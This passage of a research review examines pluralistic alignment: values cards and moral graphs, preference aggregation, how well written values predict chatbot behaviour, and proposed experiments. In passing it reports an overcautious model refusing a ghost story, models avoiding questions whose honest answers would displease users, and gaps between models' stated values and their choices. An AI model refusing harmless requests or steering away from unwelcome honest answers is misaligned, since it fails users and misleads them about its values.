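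That guarantee is weak for chatbot rules, because a single statement that everyone likes, such as "be truthful", would satisfy it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) uses a stricter version in which each chosen statement must represent about the same number of people. In its tests on real online discussions, no selection method did best on every measure.

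Klingefjord and colleagues object to rules that reward support across groups for a different reason: they think vague statements will rank highest. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers some evidence against this, suggesting that support across groups may depend less on ambiguity than on concrete solutions both sides can accept.

### Losing cards in the moral graph

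Klingefjord and colleagues also reject averaging, because it leaves out the contexts in which values apply and what people learn over time. They think most conflicts between values are illusory. Someone who rejects a slogan might accept the value behind it, or two values may suit different contexts. When a conflict is real, a third value may balance the two. If no such value exists, they leave the pair unranked. This happened about 4 percent of the time.

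That figure probably understates how often people's values conflict. GPT-4 looked for pairs in which one card could plausibly be a wiser version of the other, so participants may never have compared directly opposed values. The graph has only 100 edges, while the 85 cards make 3,570 possible pairs. Many of those possible pairs combine cards from different questions, but the rest could still include many conflicts that nobody voted on.

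Klingefjord and colleagues also found one small cycle, as when people judge exploring wiser than listing, critical thinking wiser than exploring, and listing wiser than critical thinking. They ignored the cycle's edges, the links between its cards, when they combined the votes, so cards that people disagreed about look like cards that nobody had compared. They expect cycles on questions where one side must lose, and suggest handling them with separate personalised models or a method such as voting.

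A card that loses a vote stays in the graph, where anyone can read it, which is an advantage over a reward model that stores no such record. But if the developer trains the model on the highest-ranked card for each context, a losing card affects behaviour only when it wins in another context. This arrangement helps people whose questions show what they need, such as someone who mentions a recent death, but it doesn't help parents who believe in discipline, because they may describe their sons' homework in the same words as parents who believe in curiosity.

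Minority values can also disappear before anyone votes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. In the moral graph study, GPT-4 had the different task of merging similar cards, but it could have lost an unusual value in doing so.

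### Measuring what survives

Researchers could measure at several points how well a process preserves minority views. One measure is recovery, the share of dissenting positions that an independent reader can find in the final graph, constitution or reward model. After training, researchers could ask each group whether it endorses the model's behaviour and report the endorsement rate for the least satisfied group. They could also measure how closely the spread of the model's answers matches the spread of the public's views.

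Hafid and colleagues count the people who agree with none of the selected statements and report the figure for the median political group. They prefer the median because one badly served group can dominate a worst-case measure. But that group is the one that matters for protecting minorities. If there were five groups, one of them could agree with none of the selected statements and the median might not change.

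High endorsement can also mislead. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes this criticism of the Habermas Machine, in which a language model writes a group statement and revises it after participants rate it. The ratings can't show whether participants worked through their disagreement or the model just found wording that nobody objected to.

Matching the public's spread of views has a less obvious drawback. Suppose 70 percent of parents want advice based on curiosity, 20 percent on discipline and 10 percent on family harmony. The table compares three chatbots. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each view's share of answers and its share of parents.

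| What the chatbot does | Parents who get the advice they want | Discipline parents who do | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bases its advice on curiosity | 70% | 0% | 30 points |
| Picks a view at random, in proportion to its support | 54% | 20% | 0 points |
| Guesses each parent's view and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 11 points |

The random chatbot's answers match the public's perfectly, but it gives fewer parents what they want than the chatbot that always follows the majority. A large distance from the public isn't always a fault either, because it can also come from declining to give opinions, as it apparently did for the Public model.

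### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of distance on 1,618 moral dilemmas. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and kept every clear verdict from the commenters, an average of 32 per post. They rewrote the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them, then asked a model for as many verdicts as the commenters had given. If 60 percent of commenters and 90 percent of the model's answers called the behaviour acceptable, the gap was 30 percentage points.

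A panel of ten models, including o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best, with an average gap of 22 points. It did well when nearly all commenters agreed, but its gap was about 30 points when they were evenly split. On these evenly split dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

The researchers also sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values. The ten most common values accounted for 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

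To reduce the gap, Russo and colleagues estimated how often people mentioned each of the 60 values in each topic, such as family or work. For each verdict, they used those frequencies to draw a random profile, such as three weighted values, and told the model to judge by it. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement.

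The five-point figure is suspiciously low. Even if a model's chance of answering "acceptable" exactly matched the commenters' share on an evenly split dilemma, its 32 independent answers would miss that share by about seven points on average. Reducing the average miss to five points would take about 64 answers on each divisive dilemma, twice the average number.

The study suggests that detailed values can make a model's answers more varied in a useful way. But the researchers tested the profiles on the same set of dilemmas the profiles came from, and compared them only with other ways of prompting. They could have fine-tuned a model on some of the verdicts and tested it on the rest, or given a model profiles from the wrong topic to see how much of the gain came from random variety.

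### Preference data that keeps groups apart

Preference data can be used without averaging raters' views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Distributional Preference Learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, so an answer that divides people looks different from one that everybody finds mediocre. Other methods fit a separate reward model to each group of raters or to each rater.

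Few raters make enough choices to train a whole reward model, so personalized methods use most of the same model for everyone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of basic scores common to all raters, plus weights for each person. Suppose the answer about the boy's interests scores 2 for curiosity and 0 for discipline, and the answer about computer hours scores the reverse. A parent who weights curiosity at 0.8 and discipline at 0.2 would rate the answers 1.6 and 0.4, and should choose the one about interests 77 percent of the time. A parent with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would rate them 0.5 and 1.5, and should choose the one about computer hours 73 percent of the time.

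The evidence that these methods protect minority values is thin. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 60 simulated raters, in groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. These programmed differences in taste should be much easier to separate than real disagreements about values. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the language experiments for another method, Variational Preference Learning, evaluated reward models. A reward model could predict a minority's choices well and still produce a chatbot that the minority dislikes.

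*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an average score over all groups can hide failures in the groups a method is supposed to help. It also notes that keeping several sets of preferences only postpones the problem, because the developer still needs a rule for turning them into an answer.

### One model or several

In the table, the chatbot that always follows the majority satisfies 70 percent of parents. Separate models would satisfy more only if the chatbot guessed each parent's view correctly more than 70 percent of the time. If it were right only half the time, it would satisfy fewer parents overall, but the share of discipline parents satisfied would still rise from zero to 50 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight to give average satisfaction and how much to give protecting those who do worst, a question that *Open Problems in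 Differentiable Social Choice* traces to an old dispute in social choice theory.

Guessing someone's values from their demographic group may not be accurate enough, since Sorensen and colleagues learned little from demographics outside politics. A person's own choices or values card should work better, provided the person is willing to supply them.

Personal models are also a poor fit for questions that affect other people. Someone who wants help building a weapon shouldn't be able to get it by having unusual values. If every parent's model matched their current views, a parent who believes in discipline might never hear the case for curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues value the moral graph partly because people can learn from each other's values, and personal models would remove much of that opportunity.

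The most sensible arrangement is probably a shared set of limits, with room for variation where a choice mainly affects the user. Russo and colleagues point out that most users see only one reply, and suggest including several moral perspectives in it. A chatbot could describe both approaches to homework and ask the parent which suits the boy. It would not have to guess the parent's values. Preference training might discourage such an answer, because a rater who favours discipline may prefer a reply that just recommends it. To counter this, developers could ask raters which reply would best serve parents who disagree with them.

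## Predicting what a model will do from its written values

A parent can use the "Igniting Curiosity" card to predict a chatbot's advice about homework only if the chatbot follows the card and interprets it as the parent does. Readers and models can interpret the same rule differently. The rule against scary responses apparently led the Public model to refuse a ghost story, which few readers of its constitution would have expected. Readers might also predict a model well just from knowing how chatbots usually behave, even if the model ignored its written values.

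Researchers have measured several times how closely models follow written values, usually with other models as judges, but they have rarely tested what people can predict about a model's behavior from the text.

### How closely models follow published rules

Huang and colleagues didn't measure how well their models followed the two constitutions, and Kyrychenko and colleagues found that adherence varied widely between principles. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against documents their developers had published. GPT-4.1 wrote test questions, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement in a document. A model from the same developer as the one being tested then judged whether each answer complied. Anthropic's models complied in about 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent.

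All of these models are now old. The percentages don't measure how often the models broke the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that would produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers. The ranking of developers is also doubtful, because Google's Gemini models were tested against a 2022 set of rules for an earlier system called Sparrow.

Low adherence can result from flaws in the document. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm calls for a disclaimer and generic advice. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which is probably what someone in that situation needs.

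### When the rules conflict

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that written rules don't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed.

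The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec. Three language models read the whole document and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. On the requests where the five models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues mostly blame the document, because when five different answers all break its rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. For example, if a risky request might be legitimate research, helping can break a safety rule, but refusing breaks the rule to assume the best intentions.

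That explanation is plausible, but the failure rate depends heavily on the judges. If one objection out of three is enough to fail an answer, the 9.7 percent becomes 49.4 percent. Agreement among the judges was only 0.42, measured by kappa. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. No people judged compliance, so we don't know whether they would have agreed more often.

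Compliant answers can be hard to predict too. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges rated every answer compliant. If, say, three models made suggestions and two didn't, someone who knew only the Model Spec could be right about three at most, because they would have to make the same prediction for all five. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds that the way a model interprets a rule can substantially change its behaviour even when the rule and the situation stay the same.

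### What models claim to value and what they choose

Written values can also come from the model itself. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models how much they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as work in India. Separately, each model chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The models' choices conflicted with their stated views in 14 to 19 percent of cases.

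The paper's main measure, F1, looks much worse because it ignores cases where the model endorsed the value both times:

F1 = 2 × (both against) / (2 × (both against) + mismatches)

"Both against" counts the cases where the model rejected the value and also chose the action that went against it. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.18, although their mismatch rates were only 15 and 19 percent. Those low rates overstate how well stated values predict choices, because models endorse most values and their answers would often match by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5-turbo when estimated from the published totals. GPT-4o-mini's stated values were therefore moderately informative about its choices, while GPT-3.5-turbo's were nearly useless.

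Some of the mismatches may come from how the actions were written. One model rejected "social power" as a value at work, but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating effectively and enforcing deadlines. Many managers do these things without caring about power.

In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) used the same tests to see whether training on moral judgments narrows the gap. They trained a small Qwen model on different mixtures of general instructions and moral examples. F1 was 0.849 with no moral examples, 0.852 with 10 percent moral examples, and 0.838 with 70 percent. These scores can't be compared with those of Shen and colleagues because the two papers count matches differently. Zeng and Mai did only one training run per mixture, so differences this small are weak evidence of any effect.

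The training data was also noisy. The researchers filled in missing ratings with a program that, when checked, got the exact rating right only 54 percent of the time, though it was nearly always within one point. More importantly, the test measures whether a model is consistent, not whether it follows the values it was taught. A model that endorsed every value and always chose the matching action would get a perfect score regardless of its training data.

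Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, came closer to testing whether a model follows values it is given. They had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, ranked the values by how often each won, and compared this ranking with the one implied by each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. How well the two rankings agreed depended heavily on the permitted answers. When the largest Llama 3.1 model could answer "depends" or "equal" in the paired comparisons, the correlation between its rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few clear choices remained.

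The researchers then put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas. A few models followed their rankings more closely, but many, including the Claude models, followed them less closely. This is reason to doubt that a model will follow a ranked list of values just because the list is in its instructions. It is weaker evidence against values cards, since a bare ranking doesn't describe what each value involves or when it takes priority, and training might work better than instructions.

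Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences* that dilemmas are still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the user. The estimated effect was 310 Elo points, meaning a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time. Someone who had read that a model values honesty would probably not foresee this. However, users rarely let a chatbot choose which question to answer.

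### Whether the model has a ranking at all

A written ranking of values can predict a model's choices only if the model's priorities are reasonably stable. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this stability in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, using seven moral principles. Five models read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating a different principle, and picked the worse one. A model that judges physical harm worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect for authority, should also judge physical harm worse than disrespect. The researchers used six sets of descriptions and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models.

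In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking. In only eight sets did it give the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 90 percent in every pair. Although 36 is far more than chance would produce, the researchers emphasise the failures. If the model chose at random in each of the 21 pairs, its choices would fit some ranking only 0.24 percent of the time (7!/2²¹). One close choice that goes the wrong way can also be enough to stop a set from fitting any ranking.

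The effect of order is harder to justify. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping which description came first changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. With one set of descriptions, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven violations in one order and the sixth worst in the other.

Averaging each model's choices across all the sets hid these changes. Four of the five models had a clear average ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. So a document could describe a model's average priorities accurately and still mislead readers about what the model would choose in a particular case.

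The researchers had to turn off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities of their answers, so the rankings may be steadier in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models contradicted themselves less often when choosing tasks.

### Experiments with readers

In a simulatability experiment, people read a description or explanation of a model and predict its answers to new prompts. Researchers then score the predictions against the model's actual answers. They have used these experiments for about a decade to test explanations of AI models. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) describes simulatability as one of the only human tests of how well an explanation helps people understand a model, rather than how much they like the explanation.

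In *ConSim* (2025), readers first learn about the task and may get a general explanation of the model, then study examples of its answers, and finally predict its answers to new examples. Since people can often guess a model's answers without explanations, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) subtracts their accuracy without explanations from their accuracy with them.

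*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a test in which a person sees one of a model's answers with its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions or decides that they can't be predicted. It distinguishes generality (the range of questions for which the explanation supports a prediction) from precision (how often those predictions are right). The same distinction would be useful for written values. "Be helpful" seems relevant to nearly every prompt but could lead to many wrong predictions, while a detailed values card might apply to fewer prompts but allow more accurate predictions.

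*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests in two phases whether people predict a model's behaviour better after seeing the model's own explanations. It also runs the experiment with language models in place of people. Language models are cheaper than human readers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanations. They may instead draw on prior information about how similar models tend to answer.

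Nobody appears to have run a simulatability experiment with constitutions, model specifications or values cards. The nearest study is *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), in which people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and flattery. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. But the researchers compared the predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activations, not with its replies. If those scores were a poor guide to behaviour, some of the predictions counted as wrong may have been right.

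### A test for values cards

Researchers could collect values cards, principles and preference pairs from the same people and train a copy of the same model on each. Different groups of readers would then spend ten minutes on 1,500 words of text:

| Group | What it reads | Which copy it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | About 20 values cards of 75 words | The one trained on cards |
| Principles | About 100 principles of 15 words | The one trained on principles |
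| Preference pairs | About five pairs of 300 words, with the preferred answers marked | The one trained on pairs |
| Control | An unrelated article | Each of the three, with separate readers for each |

The equal length and time prevent one group from doing better just because it had more to read or longer to study. They also leave the third group with only five pairs, so different readers should get different random samples to keep a lucky choice of pairs from deciding the result. The score for each text would be its readers' accuracy minus that of the control readers who predicted the same copy. Otherwise, cards could appear to do better just because the model trained on them happened to be more predictable.

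The test should use prompts on which the three copies behave differently. If a user asks how to make a bomb, nearly everyone will predict a refusal, whatever they have read. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts are this easy, and every group gets 95 percent of them right. On the other 20, control readers get 50 percent right and card readers get 70 percent. Overall accuracy is then 86 percent for control readers and 90 percent for card readers, so the easy prompts shrink a 20-point benefit to four points. If all the prompts were this easy, a useless document would appear to give its readers 95 percent accuracy.

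Readers could choose between two short summaries of what the model might do, such as "suggests fixed computer hours" and "suggests a project based on the boy's games". Summaries are better than full answers, which would let readers look for clues in the style. The researchers should also run each prompt several times, because nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different advice each time.

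### Prediction without causation

The cards could predict the model's answers well without being the reason for them. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Someone could therefore use OpenAI's document to predict much of Claude's behaviour, although Anthropic presumably didn't train Claude on it. The two companies want many of the same things from a chatbot. Likewise, the principles that Inverse Constitutional AI extracts can predict choices people made before anyone wrote the principles.

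A parent choosing a chatbot may only need an accurate description of the model, but people who vote on a moral graph need to know that changing the graph would change the model. To test this, researchers could reverse the edge between "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", train another copy of the model on the changed graph, and ask both copies new questions about children who lack motivation. If the new copy recommended discipline more often, the edge would be influencing its advice. If both copies favoured curiosity equally often, that preference probably came from somewhere else, such as the model's earlier training, even if readers of the original graph had predicted it correctly.

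## Effort, help and other differences that come with the format

Even if a values card does shape a model's behaviour, it may be a good guide because of the effort and help that went into it rather than because of its format. People in the moral graph study typically took about 15 minutes and had GPT-4's help in writing a card, which they could then edit. A rater who clicks on the better of two answers usually takes far less time and gets no such help. The extra time, the reflection, GPT-4's fluent writing and the chance to edit could each make people happier with the result, and some of them could also improve it, even if the format contributed nothing.

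### What each format asks of people

Simple labels are quick to give, but careful comparisons can take much longer. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), people labeled 50 short scenarios in 12 to 14 minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per label. The ten volunteers in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) rated two charts separately before choosing between them, and spent an average of 148 seconds on each pair.

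Comparing pairs isn't always the easier task. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which is about robots that assist people with paralysis, participants found comparing every pair of robot settings more burdensome than giving feedback in their own words.

Participants in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) described the feed they wanted either in an interview with a language model or through a structured form. The interview took longer, but people rated the two about equally demanding. They found the form slightly more frustrating and felt less successful when using it. People who feel they did well may endorse the result even if it is no better.

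People can like an interview and still prefer a survey. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people rated their interviews with an AI well, but many who typed their answers would have preferred a standard survey, probably because typing takes more effort. People who chose to speak their answers overwhelmingly preferred the interview. So researchers need to ask people how hard they found the task as well as time them.

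### Whether questions get more out of people than labels

The best evidence on how the formats compare when people spend equal time on them comes from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave each of 388 people five minutes to convey their preferences. Some answered GPT-4's questions, some wrote a paragraph about what they wanted, and some labelled news articles as ones they would or wouldn't read. GPT-4 then used what each person provided to predict their answers to new cases.

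Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's questions worked significantly better than labelling for article recommendations, especially when the questions were open-ended. But people labelled single articles, not pairs of chatbot answers, and they tested ordinary labelling only on recommendations. On the moral question of when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, Li and colleagues could not show that GPT-4's questions worked better than having people write a paragraph themselves. With only 20 to 30 people per method, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

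Their study also shows that a model can help people giving labels. In one condition, GPT-4 wrote examples for people to judge, basing each new one on their earlier answers. On the question of which email addresses a website should accept, this was the only one of GPT-4's three methods that did significantly better than having no information about the person. One participant had written that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People don't always know their own rules, and a concrete example can reveal an exception that their description left out.

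Blair and colleagues tested reflection more directly. In one study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Participants explained their views on a few examples in a dialogue with a language model, which generated guesses about the features they were relying on and suggestions for others. With this dialogue, another model correctly predicted 68 percent of their later judgments in the farming study, compared with 59 percent for a version without it. In the car study, the figures were 65 and 53 percent.

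These gains are promising, but the samples are tiny. The 95 percent interval for the gain in the car study runs from 4 to 27 points. Participants also labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and some said that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The model may therefore have predicted their labels better partly because it had suggested some of the considerations they used.

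Li and colleagues checked for this kind of influence by comparing the later answers of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written a paragraph. They found no difference in how often the two groups said yes. This is some evidence that GPT-4's questions didn't sway people's answers, but both groups had put their views into words, so the comparison can't show whether doing so changed their answers. It would also miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

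Asking people for reasons can change their answers, as it did in the interviews about kidney patients, but the changed answers aren't necessarily more useful for training. The judges trained on HelpSteer2 were slightly less accurate overall when they learned from written reasons.

Longer interviews don't necessarily help either. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 people for about an hour each. The people then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It scored 40.0 percent with the full transcript and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Always picking the most common answer scored 40.7 percent. Twenty-six of the people answered both four fixed follow-up questions and follow-up questions the interviewer tailored to them, and the tailored questions worked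 no better than the fixed ones.

An AI auditor found that in 85 percent of GPT-5's errors, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. People had talked about their values and fears in general terms, which seldom settled a particular dilemma. The moral graph interviews began with a specific question, which weakens this finding as evidence against values cards. But Su and colleagues recommend asking people about short scenarios that resemble the decisions a model will have to predict, and a choice between two answers to a parent's question is already quite close to such a scenario.

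### Approving someone else's words

Most people probably find it hard to reject a polite summary of what they have just said. In the interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published in full, GPT-4 began six of its replies by thanking the participant and asked her three times whether the card was right. Wu's experiment with swapped choices also suggests that people will defend a view they didn't express. No study seems to have directly measured how much an attentive interviewer raises approval of a values card.

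A baseline for approval would be easy to get. After the interview, researchers could show each participant two cards in random order, one from the participant's own conversation and one from a stranger's conversation about the same question. If 95 percent accepted their own card and 80 percent accepted the stranger's, most of the approval would have little to do with whether the card captured that particular person's values. Researchers could also tell half of the participants that both cards came from a public collection. If this half accepted their own cards less often than the other half did, some of the approval must have depended on believing that the card was written for them.

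People who supply preference data deserve the same chance to check the result. They could review their choices at the end and change any they no longer agreed with. Otherwise, a survey would compare people who had approved a finished description of their values with people who had submitted their choices without reviewing them.

### What else differed in the main comparisons

The table lists other differences between the two sides of the comparisons described so far.

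| Comparison | Time | People | Question | Interviewer or other help | Format | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph vs Polis votes (Klingefjord and colleagues) | Median of 15 minutes vs no published figure | 500 vs 300 per vote, all representative of the US | Choice of three vs chatbot rules or abortion | GPT-4 interviewed people and wrote cards vs no interviewer | Cards and graph vs short statements | None |
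| Public vs Standard constitution (Huang and colleagues) | About 38 votes per person vs staff time | 1,002 US adults vs Anthropic employees | Chatbot rules on both sides | Researchers edited the public's statements | 75 vs 58 principles | Two, trained the same way |
| GCAI vs ICAI (*Beyond Preferences*) | Extra time for reasons and a survey vs choices alone | Annotators and PRISM participants vs annotators | Which answer is better and how AI should behave vs only the former | Language models wrote both lists | Ten principles each | Two, trained the same way |
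| Constitution vs reward model (*Inverse Constitutional AI*) | Same choices | Same | Same | A language model wrote and applied the principles vs none | Five principles vs learned scores | GPT-4o with a prompt vs a small tuned reward model |
| Profiles vs past ratings (Sorensen and colleagues) | Same raters, but perhaps more ratings behind the profiles | Same | Same | Gemini wrote the profiles vs none | Free text vs raw ratings | Decoders trained the same way |
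| General principles vs crowd choices (Kundu and colleagues) | Not matched | Researchers vs crowd workers | Avoiding harm vs being helpful and harmless | A language model applied the principles vs none | Short principles vs choices | Reward models on both sides |

The comparison by Sorensen and colleagues comes closest to changing only the format. Both it and *Inverse Constitutional AI* keep people's effort roughly constant, but only by leaving out the interview, which advocates of values cards consider essential. The moral graph study includes the interview, but the method it compares against differs in almost every column of the table. The study's main results are also about endorsement, which is especially likely to rise when people get attention and help.

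### A 12-point gap that shrinks to 4

Suppose researchers tune one model on cards from 15-minute interviews and another on pairs that people judged for five minutes. They then show each group its model's answers. Of the people who supplied cards, 82 percent say the model reflects what they care about, compared with 70 percent of those who judged pairs. The researchers add a third group, whose members spend 15 minutes judging pairs and write a reason for each choice. In that group, 78 percent say the same of their model.

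The gap has fallen from 12 points to 4, so two thirds of the apparent advantage of cards came from the extra time and the reasons. The remaining 4 points may not come from the format either, because only the card group had an interviewer and a finished text to approve. With 300 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18/300 + 0.78 × 0.22/300) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance.

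The third group doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of giving reasons. Also, nobody made a card in five minutes. If cards made that quickly scored 70 percent, the same as the quick pairs, the format would help only when people had enough time to use it.

### Crossing format, time and help

A better experiment would vary format, time and help independently. Everyone would consider the same homework question. Researchers would randomly assign each person to cards or pairs, to five or 15 minutes, and to working alone or with a language model. There would be eight groups, because each of the four tasks below would have a short and a long version.

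| Format | Working alone | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | The person studies an example and fills in a blank card | The model interviews the person and drafts a card, which the person edits |
| Pairs | The person picks answers and writes a reason for each choice | The model also asks about the reasons and drafts clearer versions, which the person edits |

People who judge pairs should write reasons in every version, to match the information in the cards. Everyone should be able to review their material at the end.

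Researchers could then put each person's cards or choices into the prompt of the same language model and have it answer ten new parenting questions. A copy without this material would answer the same questions. Using prompts avoids training hundreds of models and keeps each person's values separate. If one format did clearly better, a second experiment could test whether it also did better when used to train models.

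Two weeks later, participants would return and choose between the two answers to each question, without knowing which one drew on their material. Any gratitude towards the interviewer should have faded by then. The answers should be similar in length and shouldn't quote the cards, because someone who recognised a phrase would know which answer was theirs. Asking participants at the end to guess which answers were theirs would show whether the blinding had worked.

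Blinding matters even for judgments that seem factual. When Su and colleagues' auditor knew the outcomes, it found relevant evidence in the transcript for 63 percent of a sample of GPT-5's correct predictions, but only 15 percent of its wrong ones. When the auditor did not know the outcomes, the predictions for which it found evidence were about as accurate as the rest.

A second set of blind raters, who had supplied neither cards nor pairs, should judge the same answers. If only the people who had been interviewed preferred answers that drew on cards, the interview may have changed what they wanted from an answer, or the answers may suit them personally in ways that strangers can't see. To tell these explanations apart, participants could also judge answers that drew on the cards of a stranger who had a similar interview. If they liked those as much as answers that drew on their own cards,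 the interview probably changed their taste.

The sample would have to be fairly large. Each person's score would be the percentage of the ten choices that favour the answer using their material. With only ten choices, chance alone would spread the scores by about 16 points, and real differences between people might raise the standard deviation to 20. Half of the participants would supply cards and half pairs, so with N participants in total, the standard error of the difference between formats would be 2 × 20/√N. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference, that difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error:

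N = (2.8 × 2 × 20 / 4)² = 784

Each of the eight groups would need 98 people. If a quarter of participants didn't return after two weeks, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,050. They should check whether more people dropped out of the longer versions, since those who stayed might be unusually patient or fond of interviews.

Detecting a 4-point difference between the effect of format in the short versions and its effect in the long ones would take about four times as many people, or roughly 3,100. The basic experiment would need about 300 hours of participants' time, at an average of ten minutes for each of the two sessions. At the $12 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, that comes to less than $4,000 before fees, computing and the second set of raters.

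### Equal effort and equal cost

Advocates of values cards could reply that effort is part of the method. In their view, people need time and good questions to work out what they value, so a comparison without these does not test the method they proposed. Blair and colleagues cite research on consumers and on deliberative polls in which reflection led to more considered preferences.

The extra time and questions that come with the cards are a good reason to judge the whole process when deciding whether to use it. But they don't show that the cards themselves help, because a developer could give the same time and questions to people who compare answers. Defenders of preference data can also argue that low effort is part of their method, since a developer can use the savings to hear from more people.

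A comparison at equal effort, where each person gets the same time and help, shows whether the structure of a values card adds anything. A developer deciding which process to buy needs a comparison at equal cost, where each side gets the same budget and decides how to spend it.

Comparing the methods at equal time per person and at equal cost can give opposite results. In the invented example, cards beat pairs by 82 percent to 78 when everyone had 15 minutes. But one 15-minute interview costs about as much as three people judging pairs for five minutes each, before counting computing, which came to about 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per participant in the moral graph study. If a model tuned on three times as many quick raters scored 84 percent, pairs would win by 2 points at equal cost. The structure would still have improved results at equal time per person, but not by enough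 to justify its cost.

Blair and colleagues' results show that the better method can depend on the task. They also trained a simple neural network for each person on 30 plain labels, which would take seven or eight minutes to supply, compared with 16 to 18 minutes for the dialogue. In the farming study, the dialogue scored 68 percent and the network 59. In the car study, where each label was a choice between two outcomes, the network scored 79 percent and the dialogue 65. However, that network was given 26 numbers describing each dilemma, and one given images scored only 67 percent. The language model was GPT-3.5, so a current model might do better with the same dialogue.

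Li and colleagues describe the trade-off as minimising a weighted sum:

α × cost to the person + β × disagreement between the person and the model

The weights α and β represent how much the developer cares about each. In the invented example, the 15-minute cards take ten minutes longer than the five-minute pairs and score 12 points higher, so they are worth the extra time only if a point is worth at least 50 seconds of each person's time. They would be well worth it for a chatbot that will advise millions of parents, but might not be for someone setting up a personal assistant, since many people would rather click on a few answers and correct the assistant later.
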